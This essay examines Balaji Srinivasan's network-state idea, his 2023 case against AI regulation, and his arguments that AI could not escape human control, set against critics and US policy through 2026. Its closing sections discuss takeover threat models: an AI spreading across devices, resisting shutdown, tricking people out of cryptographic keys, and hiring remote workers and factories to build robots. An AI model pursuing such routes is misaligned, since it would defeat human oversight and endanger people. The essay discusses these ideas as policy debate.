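# Balaji Srinivasan's network state and his opposition to AI regulation, 2022 to 2024

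## Srinivasan, the idea of exit and the 2022 book

Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, published a book in July 2022 on how to start a new country. In 2023 he argued publicly against regulating artificial intelligence. His opponents were AI safety advocates, who want developers and governments to guard against severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No major laboratory announced such a pause.

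An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wanted AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible, without regulation. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued similarly in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented was a form of murder. Srinivasan sided with the accelerationists, mostly for reasons that predated the dispute. He already believed that Western governments were failing, that they used fear to keep their power, and that people who disliked their rules should be free to leave and build something else. He set out these views at length in his 2022 book.

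Srinivasan studied electrical and chemical engineering at Stanford and co-founded Counsyl, a company that tested prospective parents for inherited diseases. He was later a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (tim.blog, 2021). In 2017 the Trump administration considered him for commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an agency he had attacked for approving medicines too slowly. In April 2018 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought his startup Earn.com and made him its first chief technology officer (Hackett, 2018, *Coinbase Buys Bitcoin Startup Earn.com, Hires CEO as Chief Technology Officer*). He left the following year.

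### Exit and voice

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice).

Srinivasan took up the distinction in *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, a talk he gave in 2013 at a school for company founders run by the startup investor Y Combinator. He argued that Larry Page and Sergey Brin could never have reformed Microsoft as employees number 26,000 and 26,001. They had to start Google, and Microsoft would then imitate what worked. In a country, voice means voting and exit means emigration. He said his own father had left India because no vote could have repaired its economy within his lifetime. He called the United States "the Microsoft of nations" and proposed to "build an opt-in society, ultimately outside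 the US, run by technology".

Srinivasan used the word "exit" very loosely. He counted reading Reddit instead of watching television, as well as tools that would weaken regulators. He predicted that 3D printing would make it impossible to ban physical objects and that Bitcoin would defeat controls on moving money abroad. But someone who stops watching television still pays the same taxes and obeys the same laws, and the difference between that kind of exit and emigration later became a problem for the book.

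Hirschman was also more worried about exit than Srinivasan was. He thought that easy exit could weaken voice, because the people best able to force a change are often the first to leave. But according to Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, Srinivasan told the founders that exit "amplifies voice", because rulers listen more closely when people are leaving in large numbers. Either can happen, depending a good deal on whether the rulers mind losing the people who leave.

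### The network state in seven steps

Srinivasan released *The Network State: How to Start a New Country* on 4 July 2022. Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, both praised the book. Buterin published a long and more critical review, *What do I think about network states?* (2022), nine days after the book's release.

The short definition in *The Network State* is of a "highly aligned online community with a capacity for collective action" which pools money to buy land in many places and at length wins recognition from existing governments. A longer definition adds, among other things, a recognised founder, a sense of being one nation, a cryptocurrency, a virtual capital and a "social smart contract". That last item is a blockchain agreement by which each member gives an administrator limited powers over his or her digital accounts. Nobody can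 found a network state directly, on this account, any more than an entrepreneur can found a company that is already on the stock exchange. The founder begins with a "startup society" and climbs. *The Network State in One Thousand Words* has the steps in this order:

1. Found a startup society, which at this stage is an online community with ambitions.
2. Organise it into a "network union" whose members act together, for instance by bargaining or buying in bulk.
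3. Build trust through meetings in person, and an internal economy in cryptocurrency.
4. Crowdfund physical sites: apartments, houses, eventually towns.
5. Link the sites over the internet into a "network archipelago".
6. Run a census on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check the population, income and property.
7. Negotiate diplomatic recognition from at least one existing government, and more sovereignty after that.

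A network state's land need not be in one piece. Srinivasan imagines a thousand apartments and a dozen cul-de-sacs in different cities. His example of a finished network state has 1.7 million people who earn more than $157 billion a year and own 136 million square metres, or roughly $92,000 and 80 square metres per person.

His case for the last step, in *The Network State in One Essay*, rests on the small size of many existing states and on the example of Bitcoin. Of the 193 member states of the United Nations, 20% have fewer than a million people and 55% have fewer than ten million, and social networks can be larger than that. Bitcoin grew first and won official acceptance afterwards, when El Salvador and then the Central African Republic made it legal tender. This is the weakest part of the plan. The Central African Republic repealed its law in 2023, and El Salvador's legislature voted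 in January 2025 to end merchants' duty to accept bitcoin. Would-be states are also kept out for reasons other than size. Taiwan has some 23 million people, an army and a rich economy, but only about a dozen states recognise it.

Srinivasan sees why recognition matters. In *On Network States* he describes it as a "non-binding commitment to not invade", and says that a community can write laws for its own territory once it is recognized. Until then, the community can freeze a misbehaving member's deposit or lock the member out of its buildings, while the surrounding country's police handle physical crime.

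### One commandment

Srinivasan thinks a higher standard of living is not enough reason for members to go to all this trouble. He cites the historian Paul Johnson's observation that the religious colonies in early America held together through hard winters when the commercial ones failed. He therefore argues that each startup society should rest on one moral claim, the "one commandment", on which its members think the rest of the world is wrong. Political parties offer a package of positions that most voters hold weakly, whereas a founder with one commandment looks for what *The One Commandment* calls "single-issue movers". Having only one commandment is also more practical, because a founder who tries to change everything has to write a whole social order from scratch and provokes everybody else while doing it.

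How many of the seven steps a community has to complete depends on its commandment. The chapter gives the example of a purely online "cancel-proof" guild, which needs a chat server but no land. Its members, who might be graphic designers, find work for one another and give a fair hearing to any member under attack on social media.

Two more examples need buildings. In the sugar-free society, "Keto Kosher", members crowdfund apartment blocks and gyms, and later perhaps small towns, and keep sugar and processed food out of them. In the "Digital Sabbath" society, the internet is off from nine at night to nine in the morning, and metal enclosures keep some rooms permanently offline. Neither group needs government recognition, because its rules only restrict what consenting members can do. The law already lets people go without sugar and unplug a router, and they can agree to do so together on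 property they own.

The last example, the "post-FDA society", does need a government. Its members want anyone to be free to buy or sell any medical product, which the state forbids, and private contracts cannot lift a prohibition in public law. Srinivasan offers two routes. A foreign regulator such as Malta's could back a new regime for medicines, or an American governor could declare a "sanctuary state for biomedicine", as some cities decline to enforce federal immigration law. The second route is weaker than he allows. A governor can keep state officers from helping to enforce federal law, but federal inspectors and prosecutors would keep their authority, and it is odd to call a governor's tolerance diplomatic recognition.

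Srinivasan concedes in the book's *Footnotes* that many startup societies will reach their goals without ever being recognised. So only one of the four examples requires a network state in the full sense, and its purpose is to escape a safety regulator. His moral case for it is that slow approvals have killed millions. He does not explain in the chapter how a buyer in the free zone would find out whether a drug works. In another passage, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *Balaji-land*, he describes official warnings that people will die as the "go-to technique" for expanding political power, and gives limits on experimental drugs as an example. Readers who accept this argument are likely to be receptive to his later warnings about a "software FDA".

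### God, State, Network

Srinivasan uses a theory of authority to explain why a network state might succeed now when earlier attempts at private countries failed. In *God, State, Network* he applies the term Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace, to three successive powers. He argues that fear of God kept people from stealing in the 1800s and fear of the State did so in the 1900s. In this century, he says, the Network stops them, because a crowd on social media will punish the thief, because the thief lacks the private key (the secret number that controls a holding of cryptocurrency), or, eventually, because a networked AI will notice.

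Srinivasan's argument relies mostly on encryption. He admits that officials who want someone's bitcoin can still beat the key out of the owner, but they have to find and coerce owners one at a time, whereas printing money or freezing bank accounts reaches everybody at once. He does not think the Network always wins, and he lists among its defeats China's crackdown on cryptocurrency, the European Union's data protection law and the arrest of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road. The three powers can also combine. A network state joins the State and the Network, and its one commandment is meant to supply the sense of purpose that religion once did.

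This theory is very quick as history. It has a more specific fault as a guide to founding countries, because a private key protects money and messages but not the clinics and apartment blocks that the post-FDA and sugar-free societies consist of. Kling doubts the theory even for money. He writes that governments have so far protected property better than software has, and points to the hacks, frauds and collapses in cryptocurrency in early 2022. Dave Karpf, a more hostile reader, finds the book nearly impossible to understand without a real belief in Bitcoin.

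### AI in the 2022 text

*The Network State* contains little about AI, and its table of contents has no entry for the subject. (Srinivasan revises the online text continuously, so the present wording may differ from that of July 2022.) Where the book does mention AI, it usually describes a state using it. Srinivasan speculates that after a failed coup, the Chinese government might use AI to identify anyone in its population who sympathizes with the West. It might even make central planning work by combining AI with a digital currency that records every payment. In his view, money that governments cannot seize could end wars fought by paid soldiers, but robots need no pay and cannot be swayed by propaganda. He also sees a cheap army of autonomous police drones as the only real way around the protection that encryption gives. AI thus threatens his own thesis, because it could return the advantage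 to the State.

Srinivasan also dismisses AI ethics as a "pseudofield" whose practitioners tilt search results and algorithms towards the views of the American establishment, and he compares them to Soviet commissars. His complaint is about political speech, and he does not discuss the fear that AI could kill people. He also imagines an "AI God", a future model that gives superhuman answers to hard questions. A community could train one on the writings of a leader it admires, such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, or have it encode a particular morality. This is an early hint of the "polytheistic AI" he forecast in 2023. A one-line footnote mentions the "ender", the investor Naval Ravikant's name for an individual with the power to end humanity, but does not connect it to AI.

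In all of these passages somebody is directing the machine, and none of them describes a system escaping its operators' control, which is the possibility that most alarms AI safety advocates.

### Objections to the book

Kling asks how people would move from existing governments to a network state. Suppose he declares that his house in Silver Spring, Maryland, now belongs to a network state. His neighbours will still expect him to pay for the roads and the playground and to obey the zoning laws. Kling argues that unless each existing government agrees to release him, membership just adds rules to those he already has, and the network state is a club or a "corporate loyalty program". Srinivasan partly answers this in the book by acknowledging that existing law applies until the network state is recognised, but he gives governments no reason to surrender the revenue. Recognition by one government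 also would not bind the others, so a network state spread over thirty countries would need thirty agreements. If Malta recognised a community with a house in Silver Spring, Maryland's tax collectors could ignore that recognition.

Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, replied to Srinivasan with the economist Glen Weyl and the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter in *We need network societies, not network states*. They object that his right of exit is one-sided, because he insists on people's freedom to leave existing countries but would have them place assets under the control of a founder who can freeze those assets. Srinivasan answers in *On Network States* that members choose how much to deposit and may leave at any time to start a rival society. That is a fair reply while the society is a chat group, but it gets weaker as people move in, because someone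 whose home, savings and friends are all inside has much more to lose by leaving. Srinivasan grants that exit protects people poorly against something as hard to avoid as Google, but he sets that case aside.

The three also doubt that anyone would join. They estimate that at most 1% of the world's population would remain after excluding religious believers, people attached to a place or a family, and people without the money to buy in. The figure is a guess, and they are wrong to exclude religious believers, because Srinivasan repeatedly names traditional religion as a possible commandment. Their historical argument is stronger. Mormon Utah and the state of Israel drew on persecution and centuries of shared belief, and Siddarth and colleagues see no sign that a diet could inspire comparable sacrifice. They would prefer people to belong to many overlapping communities, each with a democratic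 say over its own affairs. Srinivasan would also let people join several network states at once, but he wants each to be far more uniform than the critics would like.

Buterin was the friendliest of these critics, and his objections are the most damaging. He would happily live in Keto Kosher, and he likes the idea of places where people can consent to more medical risk. But he thinks Srinivasan gives founders too permanent a role and has no plan for sharing power as a community grows. Srinivasan argues in the book that founders should hold power because it is "easy to give away" and hard to gather again when a difficult decision needs it. Buterin replies that control by one person is fine for something small but terrifying for something extremely large. He also worries about people who cannot buy their way out, such as the Rohingya in Myanmar, whom no country is waiting to admit. Srinivasan's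 model state, with its $92,000 a head, does not help them. Finally, he fears that if everyone who values freedom responds to trouble by leaving, militarised states that suppress exit will overrun both the places those people leave and the places they go to.

Buterin's remaining worry is that a hundred lightly regulated enclaves would make dangerous technology harder to stop, and that outsiders would be harmed. He thinks better air filters, early detection and fast vaccines can protect people from engineered viruses, whatever a distant laboratory does. But he writes that there is "no self-defense against a super-intelligent unfriendly AI that kills us ...", so he wants international cooperation and network states with limited sovereignty, even though he generally fears stifling regulation more than reckless invention.

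One early response to the review, recorded by Upcarta, was that the concept is a toolbox rather than a manifesto, and so is flexible enough to absorb Buterin's amendments. That is true of some of them. A community can adopt elections, or reserve a share of its votes for residents of its host city, as Buterin suggests, and remain a network state. The point about AI is harder to absorb. Patients who take an unapproved drug can consent to the risk because it falls mainly on them. If a community trains a model that could kill people everywhere, its members cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Those outside would need some power to stop the community that it could not escape by leaving.

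## His case against government regulation of AI

Srinivasan did not trust any existing government with the power to stop people from building a dangerous AI. He explained why on 11 December 2023, when he talked with Nathan Labenz for more than two hours on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*.

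In the conversation, Srinivasan argues that governments promising safe AI really want control over it, and he cites their record on pandemics and nuclear power as evidence. He says a first rule, however mild, sets a precedent for harsher ones, and that the country eventually ends up with a "software FDA", a regulator that approves computing as the real FDA approves medicines. Developers who want to escape it will then need a friendlier jurisdiction, which connects his argument to the network state.

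### Control and safety

"They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control," Srinivasan told Labenz. His main evidence was COVID-19. He said it was "credibly alleged" that the American government had funded the work in Wuhan that produced the virus. He also said that the government had covered this up and that nobody had lost a job over it. He therefore called asking Washington and Beijing to prevent engineered pandemics by restricting computing "the ultimate fox guarding the henhouse". He added that Washington had risked nuclear war with Russia over eastern Ukraine.

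American grant money reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, but the origin of the virus remains unsettled. If Srinivasan is right about the origin, millions of people died because scientists did dangerous research with too little supervision, which is very close to what AI safety advocates fear from AI laboratories. That would be a good reason to distrust the government as a sponsor of risky research, but it would not justify leaving everyone else's risky research unsupervised. Srinivasan also credited the vaccines to the private sector, leaving out that the US government had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether they worked.

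His nuclear example is better. He said the world got nuclear weapons but not the cheap nuclear power it could have had, because fearful officials in the 1970s wrote the wrong rules. He singled out the principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". If nuclear power gets cheaper, a regulator can decide that more protection has become reasonable, and keep requiring more until the savings are gone. American construction costs did rise steeply in that decade, although high interest rates and slowing demand for electricity also hurt the industry. But France, with a strong central state, built a standard series of reactors in the same period and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from them. Srinivasan also listed nuclear submarines among the things "we don't have", but the US Navy has dozens and has run reactors at sea since the 1950s.

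The examples show that governments can regulate badly, but they are much weaker evidence about officials' motives, which also matter less than Srinivasan supposed. Officials may want both safety and control, and a rule they favour for selfish reasons may still prevent an accident.

### The executive order of October 2023

Srinivasan was referring to Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, which President Biden had signed six weeks earlier, on 30 October 2023. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands of industry. Srinivasan called it a "compute ban" and compared it to the remark, wrongly attributed to Bill Gates, that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for anybody.

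Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to describe its training plans, explain how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. These provisions did not limit the size of models or require approval to release them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold.

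Srinivasan knew that the rule affected hardly anybody yet, but he was concerned about what would come next. "Slippery slope isn't a fallacy. It's literally how things work," he said, giving the example of the income tax, which only the very rich had to pay at first. History supports him on this, since the top federal rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, after the country had gone to war. The order also gave him some grounds for worry, because the Commerce Department could revise the thresholds without going back to Congress. The joke about 640 kilobytes was fair too, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold therefore covers more developers every year.

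Nor did he invent the idea of licensing. In 2023 OpenAI itself "openly advocated" licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. (CSIS is a Washington policy institute.)

Later events do not fit the slippery-slope argument very well. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to ask permission. The order did set a precedent, but by the end of 2025 it had led to more disclosure, not to a software FDA.

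### Three kinds of technology

Srinivasan argued that if the law bars a developer from computing, nothing the developer builds on top of it matters. He adapted the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that people who are serious about software need their own hardware, arguing that if you are serious about technology, you "need your own sovereignty".

He applied his argument to copyright, wanting India to allow "generic AI", trained on any film, song or book, as it had once allowed generic drugs. Western companies could sue in Indian courts while the industry grew. He thought Spotify had survived where Napster had not partly because it was Swedish and hard to reach. But Spotify launched with licences from the record companies, which also took shares in it, so its success better illustrates bargaining with rights holders than escaping them. India's drug makers support his case better. Until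 2005 India did not grant patents on medicines themselves, and a large industry grew up copying them. But that depended on the size of a state with more than a billion people, which a network state starting with a few apartment blocks would lack.

Srinivasan expected technology to divide along these lines into three parts, which he labelled NYT, CCP and BTC, after the *New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin:

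- American technology, under American regulation, which he expected to choke it.
- Chinese technology, centralised and closely watched. He thought China would have the cleanest data in the world, because the state can order its people to supply it, and would be quicker to put robots on the street.
- Decentralised technology, belonging to people who would bow to neither capital. It would ignore copyright and limits on computing. Cryptocurrency would pay for it: he calculated that with Bitcoin at a few hundred thousand dollars, a third to a half of the world's billionaires would owe their fortunes to crypto.

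He allowed for overlaps, such as Apple, which is American but manufactures in China, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which sits between China and the decentralised world. He also expected American AI to split by party, with Elon Musk's Grok perhaps becoming "Red AI" while OpenAI and DeepMind remained "Blue".

### Blue America and its licences

Srinivasan explained the demand for AI regulation in partisan terms. He expected it to come from "Blue America", his term for the Democratic-leaning professional class. Many of its members, such as doctors, lawyers, civil servants and screenwriters, work in jobs that a licence or a union protects. He argued that a person in India with an Android phone and a good model could now do much of that work for far less money. Blue America would therefore feel what factory workers felt when their jobs went to China, and would demand protection. He thought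 AI safety advocates would supply the excuse, and called them "useful idiots", an insult usually credited to Lenin, for handing power to a government that did not share their worries.

Some of this is plausible. Professional associations do defend their licences, and Hollywood's writers had just finished a strike partly about AI. But licences also make the timetable he had in mind less likely. As he noted himself, programmers need no licence and took up AI at once. A lawyer whose signature the court requires is better placed than a programmer to keep working when a machine can do the same job, at least until the law changes. His argument also doesn't answer the safety case for regulation, because a model that can help somebody make a pathogen can do so whether or not doctors are worried about their fees.

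Three months earlier, Srinivasan had described what his own side might do with power in *Balaji on How the Tech Tribe Can Save Our Cities* (2023), a Moment of Zen podcast episode of nearly four and a half hours, listed under 10 September. The discussion used three tribes, Blue, Red (Republicans) and Gray (the technology industry), a scheme that goes back to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The Grays would win control of San Francisco, wearing gray shirts and carrying cards that opened Gray buildings across the city. They would give the police weekly banquets, find jobs for officers' relatives, and pay unsympathetic officers to retire. Reds would be welcome in Gray areas, but Blues would be forced out: "Take total control of your neighborhood. Push out all Blues."

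The longest published extracts from the podcast are in The Nerd Reich's *Cool Gray City of Tech Authoritarians*, and The New Republic's *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of "Blues"* includes many of the same passages. Both articles are openly hostile, but the quotations are damaging even without the commentary. The podcast's listing describes the discussion as "unfiltered" and as an early draft for an essay. Srinivasan also pointed out that key cards on private buildings are already legal, and said that Blues had driven him out of the city first.

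Srinivasan's plan for San Francisco is hard to reconcile with his book, *The Network State*. Members of Keto Kosher, one of the book's example societies, join by choice and buy their own building, whereas the Blues already live in San Francisco and haven't agreed to his plan. He did suggest that the city might eventually secede. But his method is to capture a government, including its police, and use it against political opponents, which is much closer to control than anything in Biden's executive order on AI.

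### Accelerators and decelerators

Srinivasan did not call himself an effective accelerationist (e/acc) when he spoke to Labenz. He placed e/acc on the boundary between American and decentralised technology, which suggests that he saw it as close to his own position but still partly tied to the United States. He did, however, share its opponents. He said politics was turning into a contest between "Uncle Ted" and "Uncle Fred", with each camp drawing from both left and right. Uncle Ted is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who stands for people who want to slow down or go back to nature, while Uncle Fred is Friedrich Nietzsche, who stands for those who want to improve themselves and reach the stars. Srinivasan said he had described this division years before the AI debate.

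Labenz, who was sitting across from him, was a counterexample. He described himself as a techno-optimist and a libertarian on almost every issue. He hoped AI would give everyone good medical advice for pennies, but it was also the one technology that worried him. Buterin's position was similar, and neither man should be grouped with Kaczynski.

Andreessen favored much the same policy as Srinivasan, but for different reasons. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he warned that established companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors, and he called China winning the AI race the greatest risk. He wanted the United States to win, whereas Srinivasan thought the country was finished and that its technologists should stop identifying with it.

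They also differed over what to do. Andreessen's firm used voice, in Hirschman's sense. It helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and began with more than $100 million from the firm and other donors. By October 2026 the fund was in trouble and had reported no new donations for a quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

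Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a careful case for openness in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (July 2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer, in that nobody building one can guarantee that all its later uses will be safe. If governments license development and keep the strongest models secret, he argued, only a few companies and officials will have the full power of AI, and he thought that imbalance might be more dangerous than the models. He still wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI. His argument does not depend on a theory of American collapse, so a reader who trusts Congress completely could accept it while rejecting Srinivasan's starting premise.

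### Weak states and bad regulators

Srinivasan's view of Washington appears contradictory. He told Labenz that AI safety advocates were praying to a "dead God" that could not clean the streets of San Francisco, and that asking the government to regulate AI was like asking the Soviet Union in 1989 to regulate the internet. Yet he also feared that it would strangle the AI industry.

Srinivasan argued that Blue America would "probably succeed in choking the life out of AI" within its own territory, but that this territory was shrinking, so it would have "more power over fewer people". It is also easier for a state to forbid than to protect. For example, a state that cannot build a railway can still refuse a permit for one.

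That is coherent, but it weakens his case, because the state he fears is strong enough to enforce a safety rule. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre full of specialised chips, and officials who can find such a building to stifle it can also find it to stop a dangerous training run. They might still lack the judgement to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. This is a serious worry, and it is the main point of the comparison with the FDA, though the FDA's record is mixed. The agency has delayed useful drugs, but in 1960 and 1961 its reviewer Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

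The stronger half of Srinivasan's answer is that an American rule does not bind a Chinese laboratory. A policy, he said, needs "guys with guns" to enforce it. How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign laboratories are. An American rule covers nearly all the danger if they are ten years behind, but if they are a few months behind, it delays the danger by only a few months unless other governments join in.

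Labenz raised a different difficulty near the end. If a government laboratory did leak the coronavirus, he said, it would be strange to respond by sending a kit for altering viruses to every home in the world and hoping that people found something useful. He thought the push to put powerful AI into everybody's hands looked rather like that. Srinivasan agreed with the logic, saying "just because a is bad does not mean that b is good". He also granted that a highly competent government might strike the right balance ("I can't say it's impossible"), but said that this government would not.

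With that concession, he objects to a particular regulator rather than to regulation itself. The obvious next question is whether someone else could regulate AI, such as independent auditors, courts awarding damages, or several governments checking one another. He did not examine these alternatives and instead returned to the decline of Washington.

Labenz had also pointed out, much earlier, that the whole analysis assumed AI would remain a fairly normal technology. Someone worried about losing control of AI would consider it a good outcome if Hollywood were suing Indian developers in an Indian court. Srinivasan's case against regulation therefore depends heavily on his separate case that AI cannot escape human control.

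### The record to December 2026

The American government moved away from regulation after Trump returned to office in January 2025. It revoked Biden's order and opposed the states' attempts to write their own rules, as CSIS notes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding weaknesses in software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says a "remarkable shift" in the debate began with that announcement and was most visible among Trump's officials.

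The White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently in part because hackers might get hold of it. Another reason, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration also took up government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea its officials had once mocked. An executive order on the cyber risks of advanced models followed, as did a federal ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, called the ban chaotic.

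The US government sorts users by nationality and is concerned about its own priority for computing power, which shows that it is interested in control. This is the best evidence for Srinivasan's view since he gave it. It also weakens his comparison with the Soviet Union, which had ceased to exist by the end of 1991, because the US government could still tell the leading laboratories whom to serve three years after he spoke.

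Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but none is law.

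| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for harm to third parties |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act fits the name "software FDA" far better than Biden's order did, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Biden's order was no longer in force when the move toward this kind of regulation began, and officials changed their minds because of what a new model could do, not through the creeping precedent Srinivasan described. A defender of Srinivasan could still fairly say that the country ended up where he warned it would, three years later.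 Two of the bills also give the testing to outside organisations, which partly answers his complaint about incompetent officials, though the government would still have to choose and supervise the testers.

He was more clearly wrong about who would want regulation. In September the heads of all the major AI companies asked for a slowdown and a federal law. Trump called the request a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. In a poll that month, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). These figures are hard to explain as a panic among licensed professionals. California's proposal in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories does fit his picture of a Blue state (Hashim, Irwin and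 Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

American companies still make the strongest models in December 2026, but this does not refute Srinivasan's forecast that regulation would stifle them, because there was very little federal regulation for most of the period. His map of three technologies has proved less accurate. He expected China to represent central control and the decentralised world to represent AI that anyone could run. But the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and only some months behind the American leaders. A developer in Bangalore who wants to depend on neither Washington nor Beijing will probably start with a Chinese model, whose maker is subject to Beijing's authority.

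## His case that AI would not escape human control

Srinivasan expected AI to cause a great deal of disruption, and he told Labenz that he looked forward to it automating lawyers. He denied only that people would lose the power to stop it. He gave most of his reasons in one very long answer in The Cognitive Revolution interview. He returned to several of them in the summer of 2025 in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, where he described today's AI as "constrained" rather than omnipotent.

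### Chaos and cryptography

Some people who worry about superintelligence picture a machine that can think for the equivalent of a million years before each move. Srinivasan objected that for some forecasts no amount of thinking helps. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the starting conditions grows exponentially. An initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how fast that system diverges. A forecast therefore stays within a tolerance Δ for a time of about

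T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The forecast time grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 7/λ to it, whoever is forecasting. Srinivasan suggested that people could build "AI immune" systems on this principle.

This limit is mathematical, so faster computers will not remove it. But it applies to people too, and a machine competing with them only needs to predict slightly further ahead than they do. Srinivasan said one would have to react to such systems in real time, which computers do faster than people. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, since a small push has a large effect. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle.

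Srinivasan's argument from cryptography was that an AI could invent a photograph but could not forge the digital signature of the person who vouched for it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. He wanted people to record such signatures on a blockchain, but acknowledged that they would show only who had vouched for the picture and when.

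The security of these signatures is an assumption. Srinivasan admitted in 2023 that some of his argument would fail if somebody proved that P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question is still open. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that the signatures are secure, because the particular problem behind a signature might still be easy to solve. In the 2025 essay he drops the caveat and writes that AI "provably" cannot solve cryptographic equations, although no such proof exists.

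Cryptographers expect that a large quantum computer would break many of the digital signatures in use today, and they have designed post-quantum standards to withstand one. They trust those standards because everyone who has tried to break them has failed, but an AI that was better at mathematics than earlier ones could succeed.

When a reader put Srinivasan's argument to Tomás Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, Pueyo answered that encryption is no barrier if an AI can trick people into giving up their keys. Srinivasan thought that cryptocurrency had largely solved this problem because people who are careless with the key to a wallet lose their money, though many still lose it this way.

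### The off switch

Srinivasan argued that people could stop an AI by disconnecting the chips it runs on or pouring water on them. He said that there was "almost nothing living that we haven't been able to kill". If an AI spread from machine to machine like Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, he thought Apple, Google and Microsoft could remove it by sending a software update to a billion devices. In his view, Bitcoin was the nearest thing to a program that nobody can turn off, and it survived only because millions of people kept it going.

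Bitcoin is an awkward example for him. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, but the network kept running because people elsewhere were making money from it. A useful AI would have many more customers with a reason to keep it running, and its operators would have to notice a problem before they considered switching it off. Srinivasan is right that AI depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres that people run, and this is still true in December 2026. But whether those people would act in time depends on institutions, and he had spent much of the conversation arguing that the most powerful ones were incompetent.

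### Robots and hired hands

Srinivasan kept asking, "What's the actuator?" He meant the thing that would physically kill people after somebody pressed enter, and he could think of only two possibilities, a drone or a person whom an AI had persuaded to kill.

He argued that an AI could not survive without people unless it had hundreds of millions or a billion robots to dig up ore, build data centres and generators, and defend them all against attack. He dismissed the idea that microscopic machines could offer a short cut, since decades of writing about them had produced no artificial ones that could copy themselves. He also thought the human immune system was very good at dealing with new viruses, although he had earlier blamed a laboratory virus for millions of deaths.

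The programmer George Hotz, whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, has defended the argument from friction more recently. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he points out that a chip takes three months to make, that suppliers send the wrong part, and that a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat no matter how intelligent the customer is. This is a good argument against a takeover in an afternoon but a weaker one against a takeover in ten years. Hotz himself expects machines, or some hybrid, to succeed humanity in the long run.

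Pueyo thinks an AI could overcome the friction in months by using people. It could open companies and bank accounts online, hire remote workers, and send designs to Chinese factories, which would make the parts and ship them back. Once it owned factories that built robots, it would no longer need the workers. The timetable is a guess, but the plan doesn't require the AI to hypnotise anyone, or the workers to know who employs them.

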